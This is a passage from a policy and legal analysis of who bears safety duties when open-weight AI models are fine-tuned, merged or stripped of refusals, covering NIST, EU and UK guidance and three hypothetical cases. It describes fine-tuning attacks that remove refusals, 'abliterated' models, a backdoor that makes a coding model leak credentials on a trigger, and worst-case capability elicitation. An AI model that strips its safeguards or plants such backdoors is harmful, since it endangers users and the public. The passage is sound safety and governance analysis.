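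The second draft appeared on 15 January 2025, and NIST accepted comments until 15 March. The draft's legal basis was partly a 2023 executive order, which the new administration revoked five days after the draft appeared. In June 2025 the government re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

NIST's list of news and publications, which runs into spring 2026, includes two later documents in the same series: AI 800-3, on the statistics of model evaluations, and AI 800-4, on practices and challenges after deployment. The list does not include a final AI 800-1, but there is no sign that NIST withdrew the draft. As of late 2026, AI 800-1 is therefore best described as a public draft that developers may follow, with no announced completion date.

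CAISI has tested some open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. A government evaluation of an original model could give modifiers a baseline that doesn't depend on the developer's account, but it wouldn't measure how the modifiers' own training had changed the model.

### British research and advice from industry

The UK's AI Security Institute has so far contributed research on safeguards more than a division of duties. Its post on managing the risks of open-weight models calls these models essential to open research but warns that harmful capabilities can spread rapidly and irreversibly. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the institute's broader plan to work with leading developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, rather than to impose requirements on them.

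An original developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the data before the main training run. This should last longer than trained refusals, because a modifier would have to teach the model the missing material. Developers have sometimes cited it to justify publishing weights. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) tested the method on models that work with proteins. Filtering reduced the targeted abilities and left others largely intact, but it didn't necessarily hold up against fine-tuning.

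These models are specialised and smaller than the leading language models, so the result may not carry over to the 70-billion-parameter model in the three cases. The institute also notes that undoing data filtering often takes much more computing power than undoing later safety training. Even so, the study gives some reason to doubt that an original developer can complete its duty before release. Filtering training data is the first of the Partnership's 15 measures, and the Partnership names the original developer as the primary actor for it. A company like the one in Case C might restore some of the missing knowledge just by training on the data its customers need.

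Companies have also begun to issue guidance for organisations that run open models. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes joint guidance that Microsoft and Nvidia published in October 2026. Its main point is that whoever runs an open-weight model may have to supply controls that the provider of a closed service would normally handle. The guidance divides the risks into five categories and 30 narrower types. It warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance on tasks.

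That warning is more useful to the hospital in Case A than the Partnership's entire row for modifiers, because it describes the team's mistake of treating good summaries as evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests.

The guidance also recommends checking a model's origin before testing its behaviour. An organisation should use a cryptographic signature to confirm that it has the file the developer published, and if there is no signature, record that as an open risk. Markovic describes an experiment that shows why testing alone isn't enough. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in a small open model. When the trigger appeared while the model was working as a coding assistant, the model leaked the project's credentials.

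Both companies giving this advice sell services or hardware to the businesses they are addressing. Their advice suits an organisation with a security department better than a three-person team. The original developer still has to sign the file and explain what the model's safeguards depend on, even if whoever runs the model has duties too.

*Beyond the Binary* compares practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom. It finds no commonly adopted standards for advanced open-weight models, and large differences between developers and between jurisdictions. A modifier who starts from a Chinese model, uses an American host and works in Europe could therefore find three sets of advice, and the parties involved may not have committed to following any of them.

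### Finding the right row

Both schemes rely on a party being able to identify its role and then look up its duties. The hospital in Case A has some trouble identifying its role. It fine-tuned the model, so it is a modifier, but it also built the summariser and runs it for its own staff.

Under the Partnership's scheme, a modifier is a primary actor for one measure. If the hospital also counts as an application builder, it becomes a primary actor for six measures and a secondary actor for five. The six include labelling AI-generated content and publishing regular transparency reports, which seem excessive for a tool that only hospital staff can use. Safety evaluations, however, are still only a secondary duty. The hospital would probably satisfy its main duty, checking that outputs are safe for the intended use, by reviewing more summaries.

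The NIST draft comes closer to recommending the refusal test. Under its fifth objective, it recommends gathering evidence that safeguards work before relying on them, for example by having testers attack them. A hospital that followed this recommendation would put some dangerous requests to the fine-tuned model and discover the problem. But its team would first have to recognise that guidelines on weapons and cyberattacks apply to a program for summarising notes, and then pick out this recommendation from eight practices under the fifth and sixth objectives, including a bounty programme for people who report flaws. NIST allows organisations to skip practices that don't suit them, which is reasonable, but a team that doesn't know fine-tuning weakens refusals could easily skip testing the safeguards.

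The draft also excludes accidents, the harm a hospital would worry about most. If fine-tuning made the model omit a patient's allergy from a summary, the draft would not apply, but the Partnership's scheme would cover the omission under safety measures for the modifier's own use.

Under the Partnership's scheme, the biology company in Case C would clearly be a secondary actor for evaluations, because it modifies a model and has no product of its own beyond that model. The original developer would be the primary actor, but it has already evaluated its own model and doesn't have the company's version. Only the company can arrange the necessary test, yet its role in the table is merely to consider, adapt or support it.

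Under the NIST draft, the company could also follow the objective on measurement, which is not one of the two recommended to modifiers. It could start with the draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse. Like other developers, it would still have difficulty assessing these risks because, as NIST acknowledges, the necessary expertise is scarce and the relevant information may be closely guarded. The advice to use the original developer's results as a starting point might even mislead the company, because those results were reassuring and were correct when the developer published them.

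NIST's advice to the original developer could help more. If the developer had fine-tuned the model on biology during its own tests, it might have seen how much the scores could rise, and either kept a larger margin or warned modifiers about this kind of training. With that warning in the documentation, the company would have known that its project needed a new evaluation.

| | Partnership on AI's scheme | NIST AI 800-1 (second draft) |
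|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Reckless use and deliberate misuse | Deliberate misuse that threatens public safety |
| Main audience | Original developers, with entries for three other roles | Original developers, with short advice for eight other groups |
| Modifier's clearest duty | Safety measures for its own use | Start from the developer's information; mitigate and monitor |
| Case A: does it lead to a refusal test? | Only if the hospital infers it from advice to preserve safeguards | Yes, if the hospital reads the fifth objective and sees that it applies |
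| Case C: does it lead to a new capability evaluation? | As something to consider | Only if the company goes beyond the two objectives recommended to it |

A party's role is a good guide to what it can see and control, so the advice to hosts is fairly usable. A host can moderate uploads whatever the models do. The label "modifier" is much less informative because it covers both people who have changed almost nothing and people who have changed the one ability that matters for safety. Both schemes could be more useful to modifiers if they assigned tasks by the type of change as well as by role. For example, anyone who trains the weights would repeat the refusal tests, and anyone who trains a model in a field such as biology or hacking would also arrange a new dangerous-capability evaluation.

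## The original developer's duty to anticipate modification

An original developer can do part of a modifier's testing in advance by modifying the model before release and measuring the result. How much of this testing the developer should have to do depends on which modifications it could have expected.

### Possible, foreseeable and probable changes

Almost any change to a model is possible once someone has its weights, so a duty to prepare for every possible change would have no limit. A duty to prepare only for probable changes would leave out nearly all the dangerous ones, because the typical modifier wants something harmless. A foreseeable modification, which falls between these extremes, is one that an informed original developer could expect others to make, given known methods and their cost.

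A change can be foreseeable even if very few modifiers would make it. If each of n modifiers independently has a probability p of training the model for some harmful purpose, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each modifier independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a particular change to a model, the chance that at least one of them makes it is about 1% with 100 modifiers, 63% with 10,000, and more than 99.9% with 100,000. The developer of a popular model should therefore expect changes that the developer of an obscure one could reasonably ignore.

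Because of the word "informed", a developer can't escape the duty by not reading the research on fine-tuning. But it is fair to judge a developer by what people knew when the model was released, since nobody can test a training method that doesn't exist yet.

OpenAI applied a similar standard to gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls for testing a "reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". "Malicious" is too narrow, because the hospital in Case A and the biology company in Case C mean no harm, and a developer could easily expect both kinds of change. OpenAI's own researchers, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that dangerous capability could be a by-product of training a model for harmless scientific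 or security work.

### The argument for the duty, and objections to it

The argument for this duty is that people know cheap ways to make a model more dangerous, and the original developer can test for these changes before release but cannot take the weights back once it has published them. The developer should therefore assess both the model it releases and the models that others are likely to make from it.

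The claim about cost is easiest to defend for refusals. If a rented processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second and costs $2.50 an hour, the hospital's training run, which weakened the model's refusals by accident, would cost about $75. People also remove refusals deliberately. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe*, hundreds of "abliterated" versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release.

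Adding dangerous capability costs more. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that well-resourced actors pose most of the risk. (Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, jointly produced the framework.) These requirements are a good reason to expect fewer such changes, but developers can still foresee them. At the prices above, the biology company's training in Case C would cost about $110,000, which a small company with investors could probably afford.

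A critic of the second step could say that testing is hopeless because too many changes are possible. Williams and colleagues also doubt that developers can predict and analyse them all, even for models behind a paid interface. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists how to choose the modifications for a worst-case test as an unsolved problem.

But the developer doesn't have to test every change, because many have much the same effect. The makers of uncensored models use different data and methods, yet a developer that removes the refusals from its own model once will learn roughly what all those versions can do. Testing one version is less reliable for added capability, which depends more on the modifier's data. The expense also seems manageable, since on the same assumptions the original model in the three cases cost about $11 million in computing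 to train. A $110,000 test would add 1% to that, plus the cost of experts and data.

The third step holds only for open weights. Tse and colleagues describe open release as one-directional, because a company can publish a closed model later but can't close one it has published. A developer needs to test a model before releasing it openly, because if it discovers a serious mistake afterward, it can't correct the copies people already have. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the fact that release is irreversible. Testing is necessary even though not every open release is dangerous. An irreversible decision can be harmless, withholding a model prevents researchers from studying it and defenders from adapting it, and better models may soon make an old release irrelevant. A developer that keeps its weights private can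 fix some mistakes later, so it needs less certainty at the start.

The hardest objection to the final step is that the uploader in Case B freely chose to remove the refusals, so the resulting risk may belong to the uploader alone. Similarly, a knife maker can predict that somebody will use one of its knives in a stabbing, but few people would hold the maker responsible.

This objection is persuasive as an argument about blame, but the duty to anticipate requires the developer to take a risk into account when deciding what to release, which doesn't excuse the uploader. Society treats explosives differently from knives, partly because a single misuse of explosives can do far more damage. If a modified model could help cause a mass-casualty attack, it is reasonable to expect its developer to have considered the possibility. The developer can leave minor harms, such as ruder emails, to whoever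 modified the model.

### When someone else commits the wrong

Courts have dealt with similar disputes about physical products. Manufacturers generally have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A chair manufacturer, for example, should expect people to stand on its chairs.

In negligence law, an injured person has to show that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm. Someone else's act between the carelessness and the harm, called an intervening act, may break the chain of causation. Foreseeable carelessness by that later person usually doesn't break the chain, but deliberate wrongdoing is more likely to.

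In the English case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped while their supervisors slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care even though the offenders had acted deliberately. Lord Reid, one of the judges, thought the later act had to be very likely, not just a foreseeable possibility. This is a higher standard than the one in the definition of foreseeable modification above.

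Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, a third person's act does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. This can apply even if the act is a crime. For example, a hotel that leaves its guests' keys where any passer-by can take them would struggle to avoid liability by blaming the thief.

Two New York cases about altered or removed safety guards are closer to model modification. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to suit its production process, and the machine crushed a worker's hand. Despite evidence that the manufacturer knew about the alteration, the state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, because the machine had been safe when sold. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a shop had removed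 the guard from a meat grinder. The same court held that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn against using a machine without its guard, even if the removal defeated a claim that the design was defective.

Under the New York approach, a model developer would be protected from many claims about removed safeguards but would be expected to warn people. A warning would help the hospital in Case A but would have no effect on the uploader in Case B. The comparison with machines is also imperfect, because an altered machine injures people near it, whereas anyone can copy an altered model and use it against strangers.

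These cases are about compensation. A regulator can require a test before anyone is hurt, so it doesn't have to prove that a particular developer caused a particular injury. It can therefore reasonably set a lower standard of likelihood than Lord Reid did, especially if the possible harm is very large.

### What the duty could require

Williams and colleagues recommend that regulation require original developers to determine which modifications are likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level, and to add safeguards where feasible. Authorities could advise on how to identify these modifications, but the developer would remain responsible.

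| Measure | What the developer does | If it keeps the weights | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test likely modifications | Fine-tunes the model and repeats its evaluations | Works before and after release | Too late to affect that release |
| Buffers | Leaves room in its safety case for likely changes | Works, and the developer can correct a mistake | Works only if the buffer was large enough at release |
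| Limits on fine-tuning | Blocks or checks training above a set amount | Mostly works, though customers may evade it | Fails |
| Customer vetting | Refuses customers with a record of dangerous modifications | Partly works | Fails |
| Monitoring | Looks for hazardous training data and damaged safeguards, and revokes access | Partly works | Fails for private copies; the developer can still watch public hosts |
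| Stated safe parameters | Says which changes it prohibits and which ones exceed its buffer | Works, since the developer can close accounts | Informs honest modifiers but is hard to enforce |

Buffers serve the same purpose as NIST's margin of safety. They are the most important measure for an open release because no other measure in the table allows for changes the developer didn't test, but they are also the easiest to set too low.

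A developer that keeps control of the weights can limit fine-tuning, but how well this works depends on the details of the limit. Williams and colleagues give the example of a ban on fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the model's original training compute. The biology company in Case C used about 1%, so the ban would not have stopped it. A limit low enough to stop the company would also block many harmless projects. A limit based on the subject of the training data would work better. For instance, a developer could permit unlimited training on legal documents but check anything that involved dangerous biology. To do this, the developer would have to inspect customers' data, which hospitals and law firms may be unwilling or unable to share.

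Vetting customers is similarly limited. A developer can refuse someone over past dangerous modifications only if it knows about them, and Williams and colleagues point out that this would require some sort of central register. Once the weights are public, the people a developer refused can download them anyway.

One way for developers to keep control of a model for longer is to release it in stages. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Thinking Machines, the company behind the Inkling models, proposes starting with access for a limited group, then moving to monitored public access and eventually open weights. Hosted fine-tuning would be an intermediate stage, since users can modify the model while the company keeps control of the weights.

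Staging also improves foresight, because a developer that watches its customers for six months no longer has to guess how they will change the model. But it learns little about people who avoid monitored services and wait for the weights to be released. Thinking Machines also benefits commercially from the stage it recommends, because it sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. The company acknowledges that it hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

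### The European Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains the most detailed official version of the duty. Developers can choose to sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code, which was published on 10 July 2025.

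The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act defines partly in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". Its opening principles say that a developer's assessment should include, "as reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture", other software around the model, and the computing power available when people run it. This covers scaffolding well. The principles also recognise the "importance of cooperation with licensees, downstream modifiers, and downstream providers".

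The requirements on fine-tuning come later and are more demanding. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how the developer releases the model. A developer that publishes weights can therefore hardly rely on refusals that anyone can remove for a few dollars. It must also evaluate how well its safeguards withstand such attacks, and how thorough that evaluation must be depends on how much its decision relies on the safeguards.

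The chapter also requires the developer to set a safety margin that allows for improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and people getting around the safeguards. All of these matter for modification. The developer's report to the European AI Office, which supervises these models, must also describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. For a model like the one in Case C, further training on biology would be an obvious condition to list.

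These provisions leave developers a lot of discretion. Tests must at least match the abilities of the "misuse actors" in the developer's own risk scenarios, but the code does not specify how large a fine-tuning budget those actors should have. It is more specific about theft, describing a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A comparable figure for fine-tuning would stop developers from choosing an unrealistically weak misuse actor.

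Some remedies also require control that a developer gives up by releasing a model openly. For example, the developer may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model if the risk becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open models to use more conservative thresholds for concerning results than developers of closed models.

The chapter might not apply at all to the hypothetical model in the three cases. Training the model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵ FLOP.

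### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss shows how a developer can meet this duty. Before deciding whether to release the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary with good technical skills, suitable data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could further train an existing model but could not build a similar one from scratch.

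They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions while it used a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, which it could attempt using ordinary security software.

They compared the result with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They reasoned that if the worst version of gpt-oss was no better than o3, it would not reach that level either.

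Fine-tuning improved many of the model's biology scores. On one test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than the human experts. On the company's own tests, the fine-tuned version beat o3 by one point on one measure and scored lower on the rest. It was still below expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

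Cybersecurity training achieved much less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management, which extra security training didn't fix.

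OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached the "High" level in either field, and the company released it. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a little to the biological capability of open models but wouldn't substantially advance it.

The study is strong evidence that worst-case testing is practical for a large company, but weaker evidence about the true worst case. Wallace and colleagues had little training data and used fairly simple tools, and they acknowledge that a modifier might gain more by restoring material filtered out of the original training. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what people could already do with those models. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, though it involved outside testers.

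The negative result in cybersecurity is also out of date, since Li and colleagues' small team later succeeded. A developer releasing a model now would have to repeat the test, because both the starting models and the methods for improving them are better than in 2025.

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* names gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to its authors whose developer had reported such tests. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned its models Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on dangerous biological, chemical and cyber tasks. It found no significant new danger compared with existing open models, although its account gives no scores.

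Its published description covers the removal of refusals but no additional training in biology or hacking. Removing refusals is a good test of what the uploader in Case B would do, but a much weaker test of Case C, where the company adds knowledge that the original model didn't have. A developer could therefore satisfy a rule that merely required "adversarial fine-tuning" with a test that missed this harder problem.

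Outside audits would help developers anticipate modifications. The AI Security Institute recommends giving auditors full access to a model, because those who can only send it questions cannot assess what happens when somebody changes it.

### Training meant to survive tampering

A developer that foresees dangerous changes could try to make them harder. Safeguards added late in training rarely last. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and found that the defences added at this stage mostly failed. Researchers often report that their defence survived thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but it tends to last only several hundred when other people attack it. (A step is one adjustment of the weights.)

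Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data is more promising. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They used a keyword list to flag documents that might contain hazardous biology. In one version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training run. In another, they used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

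The filtered models had much less knowledge of the hazardous topics and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models resisted this substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles didn't restore the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid a leading defence added after training.

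These findings are limited because the models were small and not competitive with others of their size, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about relatively safe stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Filtering also didn't stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt, where a search tool might put it automatically. A further safeguard helped with this, but no defence withstood hostile fine-tuning combined with such information in the prompt.

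O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and an attacker who can do that can usually keep training. They think good data may be the greater obstacle. The questions and documents they used reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to obtain. The cost and difficulty might deter an individual, but a biology company may already own suitable data.

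Later studies have had mixed results. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. In models of 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed about 13 times as much training data to restore the filtered knowledge as to restore knowledge removed after training by a leading "unlearning" method. This advantage grew with model size. But larger models also recovered filtered knowledge with less data relative to their original training, so the absolute protection for a frontier model is uncertain.

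*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-tested the models from *Deep Ignorance* and found that a preparatory step that takes few resources and left each model's answers unchanged could erase or even reverse the advantage of filtering. The result comes from short attacks on a few models, so it doesn't refute the original finding, but it suggests that a single measurement of how quickly a model relearns something is a poor guarantee of tamper resistance. *DETER* (2026), which proposes suppressing a subject during the original training, also warns that results depend heavily on the strength of the testers' attack.

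Removing only part of the relevant training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model performed about as well in biology as Wallace and colleagues would have expected from its general ability.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Filtering wouldn't preserve the refusals in the hospital's model, but it could make their loss less serious, because the model would know less that it should refuse to reveal.

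Given this evidence, a law that required developers to guarantee tamper-proof models would effectively ban the open release of any model with dangerous knowledge. A more realistic law would require developers to use the best available safeguards, test them with serious attacks, and report how much data and computing the attacks used. Developers could then rely on a safeguard only to the extent that it had withstood those attacks, and would need a larger buffer or a more restricted release to address the remaining risk.

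### The three cases

In Case A, the hospital's change is foreseeable and probable. People download open models in order to fine-tune them for work like this, and researchers have known since at least 2023 that harmless training can weaken refusals. Even without thinking of hospitals in particular, the original developer could have fine-tuned its model on a few kinds of ordinary text, repeated its refusal tests, and published the results with a warning. A fine-tuning run of this size costs about $75, so cost doesn't justify skipping these tests. The developer can't know how much the hospital's own data will weaken the refusals, so the hospital still has to test its version.

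The change in Case B is even easier to predict. Someone will almost certainly remove the refusals from a popular open model, though nobody can say who. Thinking Machines accepts that refusals therefore cannot count as a lasting safeguard in an open release. The developer should assess its model as if the refusals were already gone.

If the model is too weak to help with severe harm even without its refusals, the developer has met its duty on severe harm, and what happens next is mainly the uploader's responsibility. The developer may still have foreseen lesser harms, such as fraud or abusive messages, and decided that the benefits of release outweighed them. If the model would be dangerous without its refusals, the developer should withhold the weights or remove the dangerous knowledge before release. A licence term that forbids removing the refusals would not be enough, because the people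 most likely to remove them are the least likely to obey the licence.

Case C is harder. Biology is a large and profitable field, so it is easy to foresee that someone will train an open model on it, but much harder to foresee how good the model will become. Testing only the released version wasn't enough. The original developer should also have trained and tested a version on biology, as OpenAI did, with at least the budget of a small company.

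Such a test might still have missed the danger. In the earlier example of a private biology test, the developer would accept a score of up to 60 and its own fine-tuned version scored 52, so it could release the weights even with a margin of 5. Suppose the company then used years of unpublished laboratory records that the developer could not obtain, and reached 63. The developer would have foreseen the kind of change but underestimated its size.

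Negligence law often requires a defendant to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not its full extent. But that rule determines liability after a careless act, and the developer in this case may not have been careless. It did what one could expect at the time if it tested with a realistic budget and had good reasons for its margin, but not if it chose a margin of 5 because a margin of 10 would have prevented the release.

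Williams and colleagues suggest that developers state the point at which a modification probably exceeds their buffer. The developer could also have told modifiers that its assessment covered training on public biology data with up to 1% of the original compute, and that anyone using specialised laboratory data should arrange a new evaluation. The company would then have known that its data took it outside the assessment, even though it stayed within the compute limit. Only the company would have known both that the original assessment no longer applied and what the new training contained.

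## When a modifier takes on the duties of a developer

The law can treat a modified product as a new one, and the modifier as its producer, if the modification is large enough or its effects are serious enough. This is the idea of substantial change. Applied to a change like the one in Case C, it would make the company the developer of a new model, with duties of its own, whether or not the original developer should have foreseen the change.

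Regulators of aircraft and medicines already judge a change to a product by what it might affect. Williams and colleagues describe how aviation authorities class a change to an aircraft as minor if it doesn't appreciably affect such things as weight, balance or structural strength, and as major otherwise. For an extensive change, such as a fundamental redesign of the flight-control software, they may require a new certificate. Companies can make minor changes to an approved drug by notifying European and British medicines regulators, but they need approval first for any change that could affect the drug's safety, quality or effectiveness. The European Union's test for changes to AI models, by contrast, relies mainly on how much computing the change took.

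### One third of the original compute

The EU's AI Act recognises that people may modify models "into new models", but it doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider, the Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the European market. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) takes the view that a modifier becomes the provider only by making a "significant change" to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

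The Commission added a numerical criterion, which it calls indicative. A modifier counts as the provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Some developers don't publish that figure, so the Commission set two fallbacks for modifiers who can't be expected to know it and can't estimate it.

| Original model | Does the modifier know its training compute, or can it estimate it? | Threshold for the modification |
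|---|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model | Yes | One third of the original training compute |
| With systemic risk | No | One third of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Without systemic risk | No | One third of 10²³ FLOP, about 3.3 × 10²² |

The Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk is 10²⁵, and the Commission generally regards a model that generates language as general-purpose above 10²³.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has duties only for the modification, such as documenting its changes and new training data, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case, the heavier duties for models with systemic risk also apply.

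The Commission gives several reasons for the threshold. A modification this large should change the model enough that regulators and application builders need new documentation. It has probably also used enough data to raise copyright questions. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission thinks its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how the modification would change that risk. The threshold is a fraction because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed limit would be stricter for people who modify large models.

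The rule applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. If the original developer keeps training its own model, the Commission regards the result as the same model, however much compute the developer adds. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a paid interface, either the customer or the original developer may count as the modifier, possibly depending on who controls the weights. Many such customers may therefore not count as modifiers.

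The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it expects modifiers to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". It has promised to review the guidelines as technology and the market change, but as of late 2026 their official page offers only the version of 18 July 2025. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, but the summary of the amendments in the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the test for modifiers.

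The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### The three cases under the one-third rule

The estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token gives

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens.

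For the original model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that is

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

One third of this is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The hospital in Case A trained on 100 million tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The hospital's compute is therefore about 50,000 times below the threshold. If the hospital didn't know the original model's training compute and couldn't estimate it, the lower fallback threshold would apply, because the original model used less than 10²⁵ FLOP and so isn't presumed to pose systemic risk. The hospital's compute would still be about 800 times below that threshold.

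The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so the rule only compares tokens. The hospital would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens of clinical text to become a provider. At the prices used earlier for rented processors, that would cost about $3.6 million, while the hospital spent about $75.

For Case B, suppose the uploader removed the refusals by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each. That takes 2.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, one ten-millionth of the threshold. Editing the refusals out of the weights directly, as the makers of "abliterated" models do, takes hardly any training.

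The company in Case C used 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 1% of the original compute. That is about 1/33 of the main threshold but above the fallback threshold.

| | Compute used (FLOP) | Compared with one third of the original | Compared with the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: hospital | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 50,000 times below | 800 times below |
| Case B: uploader | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ | 10,000,000 times below | 160,000 times below |
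| Case C: biology company | 6.3 × 10²² | 33 times below | 1.9 times above |

Whether the biology company becomes a provider therefore depends on what the original developer disclosed. Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters, but not the training tokens. If the developer published the number of tokens, the company can do the calculation and find that it has no provider's duties. If the developer kept the number secret and the company has no other way to estimate it, the company becomes a provider, even though the model is no better at biology.

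A strict fallback protects against modifiers who would otherwise claim ignorance, and it gives them a reason to find an estimate. The Commission accepts any method that should be accurate to within 30%. But for this original model the two thresholds differ by a factor of 63, which is a large difference to depend on another company's documentation.

The company could reasonably conclude from the Commission's public explanation of the guidelines that the rule doesn't apply to it. The explanation describes the exceptional circumstances as those in which the modifier uses more than a third of the original compute. One could still argue that the company is a provider, because the compute figure is only indicative and a large gain in biology is a significant change in capabilities. The Commission does think that each case needs individual assessment.

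Merging two models is harder to classify, because it is unclear whether the second model's training counts as compute "used for the modification". Averaging the models' weights needs almost no training compute, so merging would seem to fall far below the threshold if only that step counts. If the second model's training counts too, someone could become a provider through a few minutes' work on one computer. When the Commission explains how to work out whether a model has systemic risk, it adds up the compute that went into all the merged weights. By that method, merging two independently trained models of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would give 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

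When a developer distils a small model from a very capable one, the Commission leaves out the compute used to train the capable model. The developer counts only the compute for the new model, including any used to generate private training data.

### Why compute is a poor measure of danger

The one-third rule is easier to defend as a test of who should do the paperwork. For most providers, the duties concern documentation and copyright, which matter more when a modifier has used a lot of new data. A copyright policy from the hospital would be of little use. A modifier can also estimate its compute in advance and so know whether the rule will apply, but it can't measure a gain in capability until it has trained the model.

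The same rule determines who must deal with safety risks when the original model has systemic risk, but it works badly in this case. One third of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost nearly $6 million at the same prices, while Qi and colleagues undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training for less than $0.20. Williams and colleagues also point out that any compute threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and that a modifier can stop just below it or restructure the training to use less compute.

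Several modifiers could also exceed the threshold of a third of the original compute together, even if none of them exceeds it alone. If four companies modify a model one after another, each using 30% of the original compute, the final model will have had 2.2 times as much training compute as the original.

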